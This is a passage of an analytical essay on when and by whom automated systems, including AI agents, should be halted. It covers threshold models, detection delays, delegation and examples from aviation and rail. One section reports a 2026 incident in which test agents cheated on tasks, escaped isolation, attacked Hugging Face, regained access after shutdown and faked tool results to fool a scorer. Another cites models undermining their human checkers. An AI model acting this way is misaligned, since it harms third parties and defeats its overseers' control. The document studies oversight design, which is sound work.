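Suppose a missed stop does 99 times as much harm as a needless freeze on the hospital's purchasing. The hospital should then freeze orders whenever the chance of a real problem is above 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, even if it is 98% sure that nothing is wrong. Most of its stops will be false alarms, so a low success rate doesn't show that staff are stopping too often.

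The person who decides has different losses from the hospital. If a manager personally loses 3 for a false stop, in embarrassment and complaints from the wards, and only 1 for a missed one, the manager's threshold is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. At any probability between 1% and 75%, carrying on is better for the manager and worse for the hospital. At 20%, the hospital expects to lose 19.8 by carrying on and 0.8 by stopping, while the manager expects to lose 0.2 by carrying on and 2.4 by stopping. Only the ratio of the two losses affects the threshold, so the manager and the hospital can measure them in different units.

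The model can also include other people. A passer-by who is 90% sure that someone else will press the escalator button has only a tenth as much reason to press it. If a needless stop does 1 unit of harm and a failure to stop does 99, the threshold for pressing the button rises from a 1% chance of danger to about 9%, and if everyone reasons this way, nobody presses it.

But the model explains only the behavior of people who consider whether to stop the process. Two riders at Davis station pulled at the trapped man, so they had seen the danger and were willing to help. The most likely explanation is that they did not think of the button, and changing their incentives would not have fixed that. Similarly, the Knight staff who ignored the emails did not decide that the probability was below some threshold. The remedy for both groups is to direct their attention, through signs, training, or a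 named person who must read the message.

### Commercial pressure, retaliation and blame

People who do consider a stop may face commercial pressure, retaliation or blame, and each affects the threshold differently. To account for retaliation, the model must include a loss from a correct stop, because an employer may punish a stop even when the danger turns out to be real. If *f* is the person's loss from a false stop, *m* from a missed stop and *s* from a correct stop, the threshold becomes *f*/(*f* + *m* − *s*), as long as *m* is greater than *s*. The table applies this formula to invented numbers.

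| Situation | False stop (*f*) | Missed stop (*m*) | Correct stop (*s*) | Stops when harm is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital as a whole | 1 | 99 | 0 | 1% |
| Manager under commercial pressure | 3 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Same manager, with a penalty of 1 for any stop | 4 | 1 | 1 | 100% (never stops) |
| Same manager, with heavy blame for missed stops | 3 | 99 | 0 | 3% |
| Same manager, with no loss from false stops | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% (stops at any doubt) |

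Commercial pressure works mainly through the first column of numbers. A halt reduces output immediately and everyone can see who ordered it, while the harm it averts may never have happened. Bonuses can strengthen this effect. At La Porte, the CSB found that the bonus scheme may have discouraged workers from reporting injuries, incidents and near misses, though it did not show that the scheme had silenced anyone before the accident. When fewer near misses are reported, people will also underestimate *p*, so such a scheme can both raise the threshold and hide the evidence.

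Retaliation has the most drastic effect. If people suffer as much for any stop, right or wrong, as for failing to make a necessary one, they have no reason to stop even when harm is certain. A company might promise to protect staff whose warnings turn out to be correct. That removes the penalty for correct stops, but the manager would still need to be at least 75% sure of harm before stopping, because nobody knows in advance which warnings will be correct. Protection has to cover honest mistakes as well to make much difference.

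Protection for people who make a false stop should have limits, though. If they lost nothing by it, people would halt a process at the slightest doubt, or for fun. Perez notes that London's railway byelaws handle this by fining anyone who activates an emergency system "without reasonable cause", which penalises pranksters but not passengers who make a reasonable mistake.

Companies can also lower the threshold by blaming people for missed stops. In the example, the penalty for a missed stop would have to rise from 1 to 297 to lower the manager's threshold from 75% to the hospital's 1%. Reducing the loss from a false stop from 3 to about 0.01 would have the same effect. Heavy blame also gives people a reason to hide what happened. Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines follow up every landing from an unstable approach without punishing the crew, and set targets for how often crews go around.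 This could make managers pay attention to missed stops without making pilots afraid to discuss them, but it is a recommendation whose effect was not measured.

Blaming someone is useless if they could not have stopped the process. Legal scholars call such a person a "liability sponge", someone who is held responsible for an automated system without controlling it. Perez warns that laws on human oversight of AI tend to put front-line staff in this position. A company may even find a powerless overseer convenient, because the overseer takes the blame.

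US law gives workers only narrow protection. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall*, the Supreme Court recognised a right to refuse work that an employee reasonably believes would cause death or serious injury. This right lets workers withdraw from a dangerous job but not stop it for everyone else, which some industries' rules allow. It would be of little use to the hospital clerk who wants to stop a computer from buying medicine, because the clerk is in no danger.

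### Too much trust in machines, and too little

People who supervise automated systems also tend to defer to the machine even when it is wrong, which is called *automation bias*. Their attention fades, too, when they watch a process that almost never needs them, as people who oversee an AI system as a last resort usually do. Too few alarms can therefore be as bad for vigilance as the many alarms La Porte describes. Perez describes exercises in which researchers had AI models try to undermine the people checking their work. The models succeeded as much because the checkers became trusting and inattentive as because the models were skilful. Perez also cites a review of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, which concluded that people cannot perform the checks these policies rely on.

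These findings support making it easier for overseers to stop a system, but overseers also override correct machine decisions, a tendency known as *algorithm aversion*. If they are bad at telling good decisions from bad ones, encouraging them to intervene may only replace missed stops with unnecessary ones. Knight's technicians made their problem worse by intervening, and a needless aircraft go-around or escalator emergency stop can hurt people.

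The threshold model accounts for this through *C*. If the harm from a false stop is 33 and from a missed one 99, the threshold is 25%, not 1%, and an overseer who halts the system at every doubt does more harm than good. The objection is therefore strong where stopping is itself dangerous. An abrupt halt at a chemical plant, for example, can release heat and pressure that the running process controls. The objection is much weaker for a light intervention, such as briefly pausing the hospital's agent.

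What the overseer is allowed to do also matters. Knight's mistake was trying to repair the system while it was still trading. Disconnecting it would not have sent any more orders to the market. An overseer who may pause an AI system but not change its decisions can do less damage by wrongly distrusting it, though the harm from pausing too often still accumulates.

It is sometimes better to take the decision away from people. Some aircraft have flight-control software with the authority to override the crew, and Perez suggests that the safest design may be a machine that stops itself and only then calls a person. Blajev and Curtis don't go that far for landings, but they recommend automatic warnings of an unstable approach, which they think could be the single most effective way to improve pilots' decisions. The warnings would still need good criteria. If they went off on approaches that pilots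 knew to be safe, pilots would learn to ignore them, as the staff at La Porte did with the gas alarms. Partly for this reason, the project drafted new criteria, and its reviewers asked for a trial in normal airline operations before the foundation adopted them.

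## How much time is there between warning and harm?

The intervention window opens at the first usable warning, whether or not anyone has seen it, so the time before somebody notices also counts. For an intervention to be useful, all four steps must fit inside the window:

time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < intervention window

Suppose the hospital's supplier now lets customers cancel an order within 60 minutes of placing it. The agent sends a duplicate, which appears in the log at once. A clerk looks at the log 15 minutes later. It takes 20 minutes to work out that this is a fault, and an engineer needs 5 minutes to block the agent and cancel the duplicate. Under the hospital's rules, three managers must approve the step in turn, and each takes 10 minutes.

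| Step | With three approvals | Engineer authorised to act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Understand | 20 | 20 |
| Decide | 30 | 0 |
| Act | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 70 | 40 |

If the hospital waits for the approvals, it acts 10 minutes too late. An engineer acting alone, with the same evidence and software, has 20 minutes to spare.

If the three managers each answered in 5 minutes, the total would fall to 55 minutes, which meets the deadline only when all three can be reached. If each is unreachable one time in ten, the hospital would still miss the deadline in about 27% of cases (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Letting an engineer cancel the order on suspicion, before the investigation, would cut the total to 20 minutes. The engineer could place the order again if it turned out to be deliberate.

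Sienicki and Sienicki compare the capabilities of AI systems with society's combined capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They concede that neither quantity has an agreed measure. The time condition covers much less, but both of its sides are measured in minutes, so a hospital can test it by timing a drill.

### Faster alarms are more often false

The 15 minutes for detection depend on a clerk happening to look at the log. A monitoring program could watch the log continuously, but it would have a different delay, because one odd event is weak evidence and the program has to collect several.

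Suppose the supplier confirms 20% of orders late on a normal day, and 40% when the connection that causes the duplicates is failing. A monitor that raised the alarm at the first late confirmation would react quickly but often raise false alarms, because late confirmations also happen on normal days. If it waited for hundreds of orders, it would almost always be right, but too late to help.

*Sequential change detection* is the branch of statistics that deals with this trade-off. Its best-known method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for inspecting factory output. The monitor keeps a running score. After each order it adds

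ln(probability of this observation if there is a fault ÷ probability if there is none)

A late confirmation adds ln(0.4/0.2), or 0.69, to the score, and a prompt one adds ln(0.6/0.8), or −0.29. Whenever the score falls below zero, the monitor resets it to zero, so a long quiet period can't build up a negative score that would hide a later fault. The alarm goes off when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

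On normal days the score keeps falling back to zero. During a fault it rises by about 0.1 per order on average (0.4 × 0.69 − 0.6 × 0.29). This average rise is the information per observation, measured in *nats*, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Raising the threshold by 1 makes false alarms roughly 2.7 times rarer, so the threshold needed is about the logarithm of the time wanted between them. Dividing by the average rise gives the usual approximation, which works best when false alarms are rare:

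detection delay ≈ ln(mean time between false alarms) ÷ information per observation

The table applies it at 0.1 nats per observation, for an agent that places one order a minute, day and night.

| One false alarm per | Threshold | Delay | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 observations | 4.6 | about 46 minutes | about 14 a day |
| 10,000 observations | 9.2 | about 92 minutes | about 1 a week |

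Halving the delay therefore makes false alarms a hundred times more frequent. Neither setting suits the hospital. The sensitive one leaves 14 of the 60 minutes, but even an engineer acting alone needs 25 to understand the fault and cancel the orders. Staff who got 14 false alarms a day would also soon treat them as the La Porte workers treated theirs. The stricter setting goes off half an hour after the first duplicate becomes final.

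Better evidence helps more than changing the threshold. A signal that provides 1 nat of evidence per observation would cut the 92 minutes to about 9 at the same rate of false alarms. Two orders with identical contents a few minutes apart are such a signal, because they are rare on a normal day and common during this fault.

The formula assumes that the fault begins abruptly, persists, and matches the pattern the monitor is designed to detect. A change spread over years gives very little information per observation, so it can be far advanced before any reasonable threshold is crossed.

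### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is an unusually well-documented case of warnings and delays. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

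The timeline comes from three accounts. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a study of about 1,300 records of what the agents did. Two of them are on the staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and the other is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Hugging Face, the victim, published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before anyone knew whose agents they were.

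| 2026 (UTC) | What happened, and who noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | No stop appears in OpenAI's report |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to a test run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI staff found that an internal service had been taken over | OpenAI took the service offline and replaced it; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
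| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reached the internet again | None |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server | None yet |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators | Cause unknown |
| 13 July | Hugging Face had detected the intrusion | It locked the remaining agents out |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | Neither company saw the connection |
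| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company | The companies identified the source; OpenAI blocked the test entirely |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. On 27 June, staff saw a warning sign and knew which test it came from. Two weeks remained before the first data left Hugging Face, far more than the four steps could plausibly need, so the failure was in the decision-making.

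Stopping that one run would probably not have prevented the attack, though, because the agents responsible came from runs that began on 7 July. The pause of 5–7 July was a better opportunity. OpenAI had halted its cyber tests, removed the access it knew about and reported the flaw to the software's maker. But the people leading the response did not yet understand that agents had been communicating, or why it mattered. They restarted the tests before finishing the second step, understanding, and agents were back on the internet within a day.

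OpenAI is the only source for these internal decisions. Its agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and of its own investigation. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Detection was the missing step from 8 to 11 July. Agents had internet access for more than three days before they obtained data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI's timeline shows no alert from that period. OpenAI has since widened its use of monitors that read the models' written reasoning. It says the present system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI tested this in hindsight on a single incident and gives no false-alarm rate. The monitor would be much less useful if it would also have alerted staff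 to hundreds of harmless runs that week.

Monitors also depend on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked tool results in about 7% of the records they studied. The agents were testing ways to fool an automated scorer that OpenAI was not actually using, and the fakes were small and obvious. More careful fakes would give monitors less information per observation and lengthen the delay before detection.

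Hugging Face had much less time. An agent first ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server about eleven and a half hours after the first disclosure of internal data. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator access to several groups of servers. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction of some 17,600 actions over four and a half days, including preparations elsewhere. That averages one action every 22 seconds. At that rate, agents would have taken about 27 actions while a person spent ten minutes on one approval.

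Understanding the attack also took longer than necessary. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company switched to a model it could run on its own machines, and says it then did in hours what would usually take days. A defender can avoid this delay by choosing and testing such a model in advance.

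Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, because it had the capacity and authority to close its own servers. It could not stop the agents themselves, and OpenAI, which could, did not know they were attacking anyone. The link emerged almost by accident on 20 July, nine days after the first data left Hugging Face. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked because of the attack, according to an OpenAI talk recounted in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Legal deadlines for reporting incidents, which are mostly days long, would also be too slow when there are only hours to act.

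The sharpest fall in attack activity may have been unrelated to any warning. Wijk and colleagues think that something external killed the agents that stopped together on 12 July, because the agents had not been discussing a shared limit on their running time. OpenAI's timeline has no entry for that moment. Activity had already dropped a good deal by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, so judging the lockout only by when the attack ended would overstate its effect.

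### From the alert to the halt

According to OpenAI's timeline, staff began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert of 19 July. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, at 14:43 and created an administrator account at 16:48. The published times do not show how much of the delay staff spent understanding the alert and how much they spent deciding what to do.

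It was a Sunday, and 12:03 UTC is just after five in the morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came at a weekend, as did the worst of the intrusion at Hugging Face. Neither company blames staffing, but Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend mattered there.

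OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor's alert. If the teams it pages cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, it expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, a pause on 19 July would have been due by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI reported in November that it can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but that shortens only the last step, carrying out the order.

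The last step, shutting the model down, can also take a long time. By 23 July OpenAI had recorded the whole family of experimental models as shut down, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version that was still running. The shutdown was therefore incomplete for ten days after the alert, because nobody had a full list of where the model was running.

### Effects that a halt cannot recall

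Like the hospital's duplicate orders, some effects of the July test outlasted the agents that caused them. Some agents had set up automatic messages that went out after the agents had ended. On 19 July, agents in a separate run, based on a different model, found material from earlier agents that was still there after those agents had been stopped, and used it to regain administrator access.

Outsiders may also have copies. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, an article by a security firm, describes two public repositories where the agents stored their material for about eight and a half hours. The firm's automatic monitoring retrieved 510 files, some of them taken from Hugging Face. Hugging Face could make stolen passwords useless by replacing them, but it could not stop people from reading any private code they had kept.

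People can choose when many other effects become final. An order, a payment or a deletion is final once nobody can cancel it, and delaying that point lengthens the intervention window by the same amount. If the supplier extended the hospital's cancellation period from 60 minutes to 90, the three approvals would fit with 20 minutes to spare. A bank that held unusually large payments until the next morning would give its customers a night to find a mistake.

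Keeping actions reversible for a set period adds the most time for intervention when the process is fastest. The coding agent at PocketOS finished its deletions in nine seconds. If the storage system had hidden the files immediately but kept them recoverable for a week, people would have had a week to notice the loss and restore them, without the agent having to work more slowly.

Delay mostly holds up transactions that have nothing wrong with them. A supplier cannot safely load a lorry while the hospital may still cancel, so every delivery leaves later. Some medicines cannot wait, but a person should grant the exemption, because a faulty agent might mark all its own orders as urgent. Keeping deleted files uses storage and can conflict with a promise to erase personal data promptly. It makes sense to delay only the steps that are costly and hard to undo, such as a first payment to a new account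 or an order much like one placed an hour earlier.

A delay is also useless if nobody checks anything during it. It does little against leaks unless it comes before the data leaves, because data can't be recovered once someone outside has copied it.

Where a hold is acceptable, it also eases the trade-off between speed and false alarms. With two hours to cancel, the hospital could use the stricter monitor, which gives one false alarm a week instead of 14 a day. Detection would take about 92 minutes, understanding 20 and cancelling 5, so an engineer acting alone would finish with about three minutes left.

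## Should the decision rest with the person nearest the danger or be passed upward?

An engineer who may cancel orders alone can act faster than one who needs three managers' approval. But the managers may know that the extra stock is for an outbreak, and the engineer may care more about avoiding blame than about supplying the wards. Economists treat the choice as a trade-off between knowledge and control. The person nearest the problem usually knows more about it, while the person higher up usually has aims closer to those of the organisation.

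### Approval in name only

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each put effort into learning about possible projects. The superior picks the project they like best if they learn the facts. If they learn nothing, they approve whatever the subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly could be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

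If a hospital manager must approve every halt but has time to look into only one request in ten, the engineer in effect decides the other nine. For those nine, the approval takes ten minutes without changing the decision. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the reasons a subordinate ends up deciding. Their example is company directors who get involved only when the annual report reaches them, and by then have to accept it. A manager who first hears of a fault ten minutes before the deadline is in much the same position.

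Formal authority also affects how hard people look for trouble. Suppose the manager learns the facts half the time, and the engineer values the manager's preferred solution at 0.6 and their own at 1. If the manager has the final say, the engineer's investigation makes a difference only when the manager knows nothing, so it is worth 0.5 to the engineer. If the engineer has the final say, investigating secures 1 instead of the 0.3 (half of 0.6) expected from leaving the decision to the manager, so it is worth 0.7. Giving the engineer the final say raises the incentive to investigate by 40%, but the manager has to accept that the engineer will sometimes pick a solution that mainly suits the engineer.

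In the model, if nobody learns anything, no project goes ahead and nobody is worse off. That assumption fits the decision to stop an AI agent poorly, because an agent that is already running carries on if nobody acts.

### Delegating or asking for advice

The manager could also keep the decision and ask the engineer for advice. Dessein (2002) found in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that delegating to the better-informed person is better unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the superior's uncertainty.

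In a standard example, the right strength of intervention is a number between 0 (do nothing) and 1 (full shutdown), and the manager considers every value equally likely. The engineer knows the right value but always wants a response 0.1 stronger, perhaps because engineers get the blame for missed faults. This difference is the engineer's *bias*. The loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the right one.

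If the manager delegates, the response is always 0.1 too strong, and the loss is 0.1², or 0.010.

If the manager asks for advice, the engineer has a reason to exaggerate. With a bias of 0.1, the engineer reports 0.6 when the right value is 0.5. A manager who expects this subtracts 0.1, so the engineer reports 0.7, and so on. Only vague advice remains credible. At this bias, the most precise credible advice is a choice between two messages, "mild" if the right value is below 0.3 and "serious" if it is above. The manager responds with the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the right value is exactly 0.3, the engineer wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so the engineer has no reason to prefer either message.

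Responding with the middle of a range of width *w* gives an average squared error of *w*²/12, and the right value falls in that range with probability *w*. The expected loss from asking for advice is therefore

(0.3³ + 0.7³) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.031

This is three times the loss from delegating, because the vagueness hurts the manager more than the bias would. The table shows the same calculation for other biases and includes a manager who ignores the engineer and always responds with 0.5.

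| Engineer's bias | Delegate | Ask for advice | Decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Once the engineer's bias reaches 0.25, the engineer's advice is worthless, but the manager still does better by delegating than by deciding alone until the bias reaches about 0.29. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the superior worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. One likely reason is that a subordinate who expects a veto proposes whatever will get past it.

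A company that judges its own AI product is like the engineer, but biased in the opposite direction. It knows the product best, but it loses sales from a halt and bears only part of the harm to others. Its bias may be sincere, since people who built a system may honestly read a warning as harmless. If the company's preferred response is 0.4 too weak, leaving the decision to it leads to about twice the loss of leaving it to an outsider who knows nothing.

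Nobody has measured such a bias, and an outside regulator can learn from the company's logs. If the logs let it place the right value within a range of width 0.2, its expected loss is only about 0.003, which is lower than the loss from delegating even to a company with a bias of 0.1. The case for outside authority therefore depends heavily on access to evidence. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence needed to justify a stop.

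Dessein's result matters most for interventions that come in degrees. *Accept or Reject*, a model of yes-or-no decisions, finds that when the superior has no information of their own, asking for advice leads to the same outcome as delegating. If the only choice is to halt the agent or let it run, such a manager would not get a more accurate decision by delegating to the engineer, but would still save the time that approval takes.

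### How many people must agree?

A hospital could also give the authority to a group. Say three people watch the agent, and each notices 80% of real dangers and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing is wrong. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one does not make a mistake by another more likely.

| Rule | Dangers missed | False stops when nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One watcher alone | 20% | 5% |
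| Any one of three may stop | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Two of three must agree | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 48.8% | about 0.01% |

Suppose three watchers each notice 80% of real dangers and raise a false alarm in 5% of safe cases, independently of one another. If any one of them may stop the agent, only 0.8% of dangers get through (0.2³), but the chance of a false alarm rises to 14.3% (1 − 0.95³). If all three must agree, they stop only 51.2% of dangers (0.8³). The hospital requires three approvals to stop the agent, so managers no better than these watchers would let about half of the dangers through even if they answered instantly.

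Requiring two watchers to agree leads to fewer missed stops and fewer false stops than relying on a single watcher. Whether it is also better than letting any one watcher stop the agent depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose the chance of danger is 1% and a missed stop does 99 times as much harm as a false one. If the harm from one false stop counts as 1, the expected harm is 0.11 when two must agree and 0.15 when any one may stop the agent. But if the watchers can only pause the agent, and a needless pause does a third as much harm as a false stop, letting any one act is better, with an expected harm of about 0.06 compared with about 0.11 when two must agree. The hospital could reasonably let any one watcher pause the agent and require two for a full shutdown.

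These figures hold only if the watchers make mistakes independently, and often they don't, because they look at the same dashboard. The next table gives the figures for a case where the three watchers reach the same verdict half the time, right or wrong, and judge independently the other half.

| Rule | Missed, independent | Missed, half shared | False stops, independent | False stops, half shared |
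|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may stop | 0.8% | 10.4% | 14.3% | 9.6% |
| Two must agree | 10.4% | 15.2% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| All must agree | 48.8% | 34.4% | about 0.01% | 2.5% |

Shared errors make three watchers behave more like one. When any one of them may stop the process, these errors make missed dangers 13 times as common. Three copies of one AI monitor therefore add much less safety than three independent monitors would. Monitors built on different models may not be much better, because Kim and colleagues found that such models often make the same mistake. A clerk who counts the boxes in the storeroom would probably add more safety than another program that reads the same log.

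### Why fewer people should be able to restart

If each of the three watchers can restart the agent as well as stop it, much of the protection disappears, because any one of them who misses a continuing danger can switch the agent back on. Each watcher misses the danger 20% of the time, so at least one misses it in 48.8% of cases (1 − 0.8³), the same failure rate as when all three had to agree to stop. If all three must agree to restart, they restart a dangerous agent in only 0.8% of cases, though they also delay 14.3% of safe restarts.

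A delay in restarting is usually acceptable because a restart can wait for evidence, unlike a stop, which has to beat a deadline. The delay becomes harmful when the wards are running low on supplies. Restricting the power to restart also makes every false stop last longer, which is a reason to stop less readily. If a hospital gives that power to only one person, any pause that occurs while that person is on holiday becomes a long shutdown.

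### Car plants, refineries and trains

According to Perez, legal control over stopping grows more elaborate as hazards become harder to recognise and stopping becomes more dangerous. Anyone may press an escalator's stop button, but the division of authority differs between car plants, refineries and underground trains.

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who finds a defect, a missing part or a safety problem pulls a cord called the *andon* (Toyota has been replacing it with a button since 2014). The first pull calls the team leader and leaves the line running. If the worker and leader can solve the problem, they pull the cord again to keep the line moving. Otherwise it stops. The worker needs no approval, and the leader can prevent a stop only by dealing with the problem. This works when a fault leaves the leader enough time to walk over, but it would have been too slow for the nine-second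 deletion at PocketOS.

Refineries are more restrictive, because an abrupt shutdown can itself cause an accident. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* requires procedures that give three different powers:

- Any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm.
- Any employee may recommend that the operator in charge of a unit shut it down, partly or completely.
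- The qualified operator in charge may order the shutdown.

A qualified operator is someone who has shown through training that they can do the job safely. The decision therefore stays close to the danger but rests with a person who knows how to shut the unit down. The refinery must also record every recommendation and every shutdown, which makes it harder for managers to claim later that nobody warned them. The stop-work provision sets no deadline for the operator to answer a recommendation, but written hazard reports must get a written response within 30 days.

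The same structure would suit a hospital that runs several connected agents. Anyone could recommend a halt, and a trained person on each shift could order it.

On the London Underground, the effect of a passenger's alarm depends on where the train is. *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, explains the system. If any part of the train is at a platform, the alarm applies the emergency brake. Between stations, it alerts the driver and the train continues to the next station, because staff can deal with most emergencies better there than in a tunnel.

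On 25 August 2013, smoke from a faulty motor entered a crowded train at Holland Park station. A passenger's alarm stopped the train after it had moved about five metres, with the front of the first car in the tunnel. The rules would have required the driver to open the doors before investigating if the whole train had been at the platform. Because part of it was in the tunnel, where passengers getting out could have touched a live rail, the driver had to investigate first.

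Passengers set off seven alarms in almost three minutes. The driver thought there was only one, and misheard shouts of "fire" as "fight". The doors stayed shut for almost four minutes, while about 13 people, including children, climbed out between the cars. Controllers watched them on camera but could not warn the driver, who had gone into the train without a radio. Nobody reported an injury, and there was no fire. The same smoke and spreading fear led to all seven alarms, so they were not seven independent pieces of evidence.

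The passengers had the authority to stop the train but not to open its doors, so stopping it trapped them with the smoke. A hospital that lets anyone pause an agent should also decide who will look into the pause, how quickly, and what state the pause should leave the agent's work in. Pausing an agent after it has cancelled an old order but before it has placed the new one could leave a ward with no order in place.

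Restarting was more restricted. A manager inspected the train and reported that it was not on fire, but only the fire brigade could give the all-clear to reopen the station. The brigade reached the platform 15 minutes after the train had stopped, and the station reopened half an hour after that.

Almost the same thing happened ten years later. RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common London Underground* (2024) describes how an alarm stopped a train in May 2023 with two of its six cars in the tunnel. About 100 of some 500 passengers climbed out, some through broken windows, before staff began opening the doors. London Underground had used the Holland Park incident as a training example for several years and then dropped it.

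### When two authorities give opposite orders

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. The Tupolev's crew had obeyed an air traffic controller in Zurich, while the Boeing's crew had obeyed TCAS, an on-board device that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructed the last minute in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

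| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend, and the crew begins to |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not notice the message |
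| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

The BFU concluded that the controller's order would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. Either solution would have worked alone, but one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

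The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official role on that flight, pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. His reply was consistent with the airline's manual, which gave the controller the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, and international rules left pilots free to use their own judgement. The Boeing's operator had trained its crews from a clearer American document.

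A precedence rule would have been unnecessary if the controller had noticed the conflict sooner. The controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled a visual alert that would have given about two and a half minutes' warning.

The danger of conflicting orders was known before the Überlingen collision. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) describes how two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people on board nearly collided in January 2001, after a trainee controller contradicted TCAS. Three months after Überlingen, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever the controller says. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopted that rule in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*.

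*ACAS Bulletin 22* explains that pilots must follow the controller until TCAS issues an instruction to climb or descend, and must then follow TCAS. The British version of the rule, the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, makes an exception if obeying TCAS would endanger the aircraft. Authority passes to TCAS at an event the crew can recognise at once, so nobody has to work out who is better informed. TCAS is a sensible choice for the last seconds because it coordinates the two aircraft. At Überlingen, the controller could not see its instructions, and the radar screen could not show the Boeing's descent until 20 seconds before the collision.

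People do not always follow a clear rule. ICAO notes that pilots sometimes ignore TCAS instructions or do the opposite. Learmount, writing for FlightGlobal, describes a near miss in which one crew climbed on a controller's order while the other climbed on a TCAS instruction. The aircraft passed 400 feet apart vertically.

The hospital could have the same problem even if everyone agreed to intervene. Its engineer might remove duplicate orders by keeping the earliest and cancelling the rest, while the supplier's software keeps only the latest. Either method works alone, but if both run, every order is cancelled and no medicine arrives. The two organisations need to agree in advance whose correction applies and from when. If one person orders the agent to halt and another orders it to continue, the halt should normally stand until someone with the authority to restart the agent lifts it. This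 rule works only where halting is safe, so it would not work for an aircraft in flight.

### False and forged stop orders

Whoever presses an escalator's stop button is standing next to it, so there is little doubt that someone there wanted it to stop. But a remote order could come from anyone. A rival, blackmailer or prankster could phone a hospital, pose as a manager and have purchasing frozen. The recipient therefore has to establish who sent the order and whether that person is authorized to stop that system.

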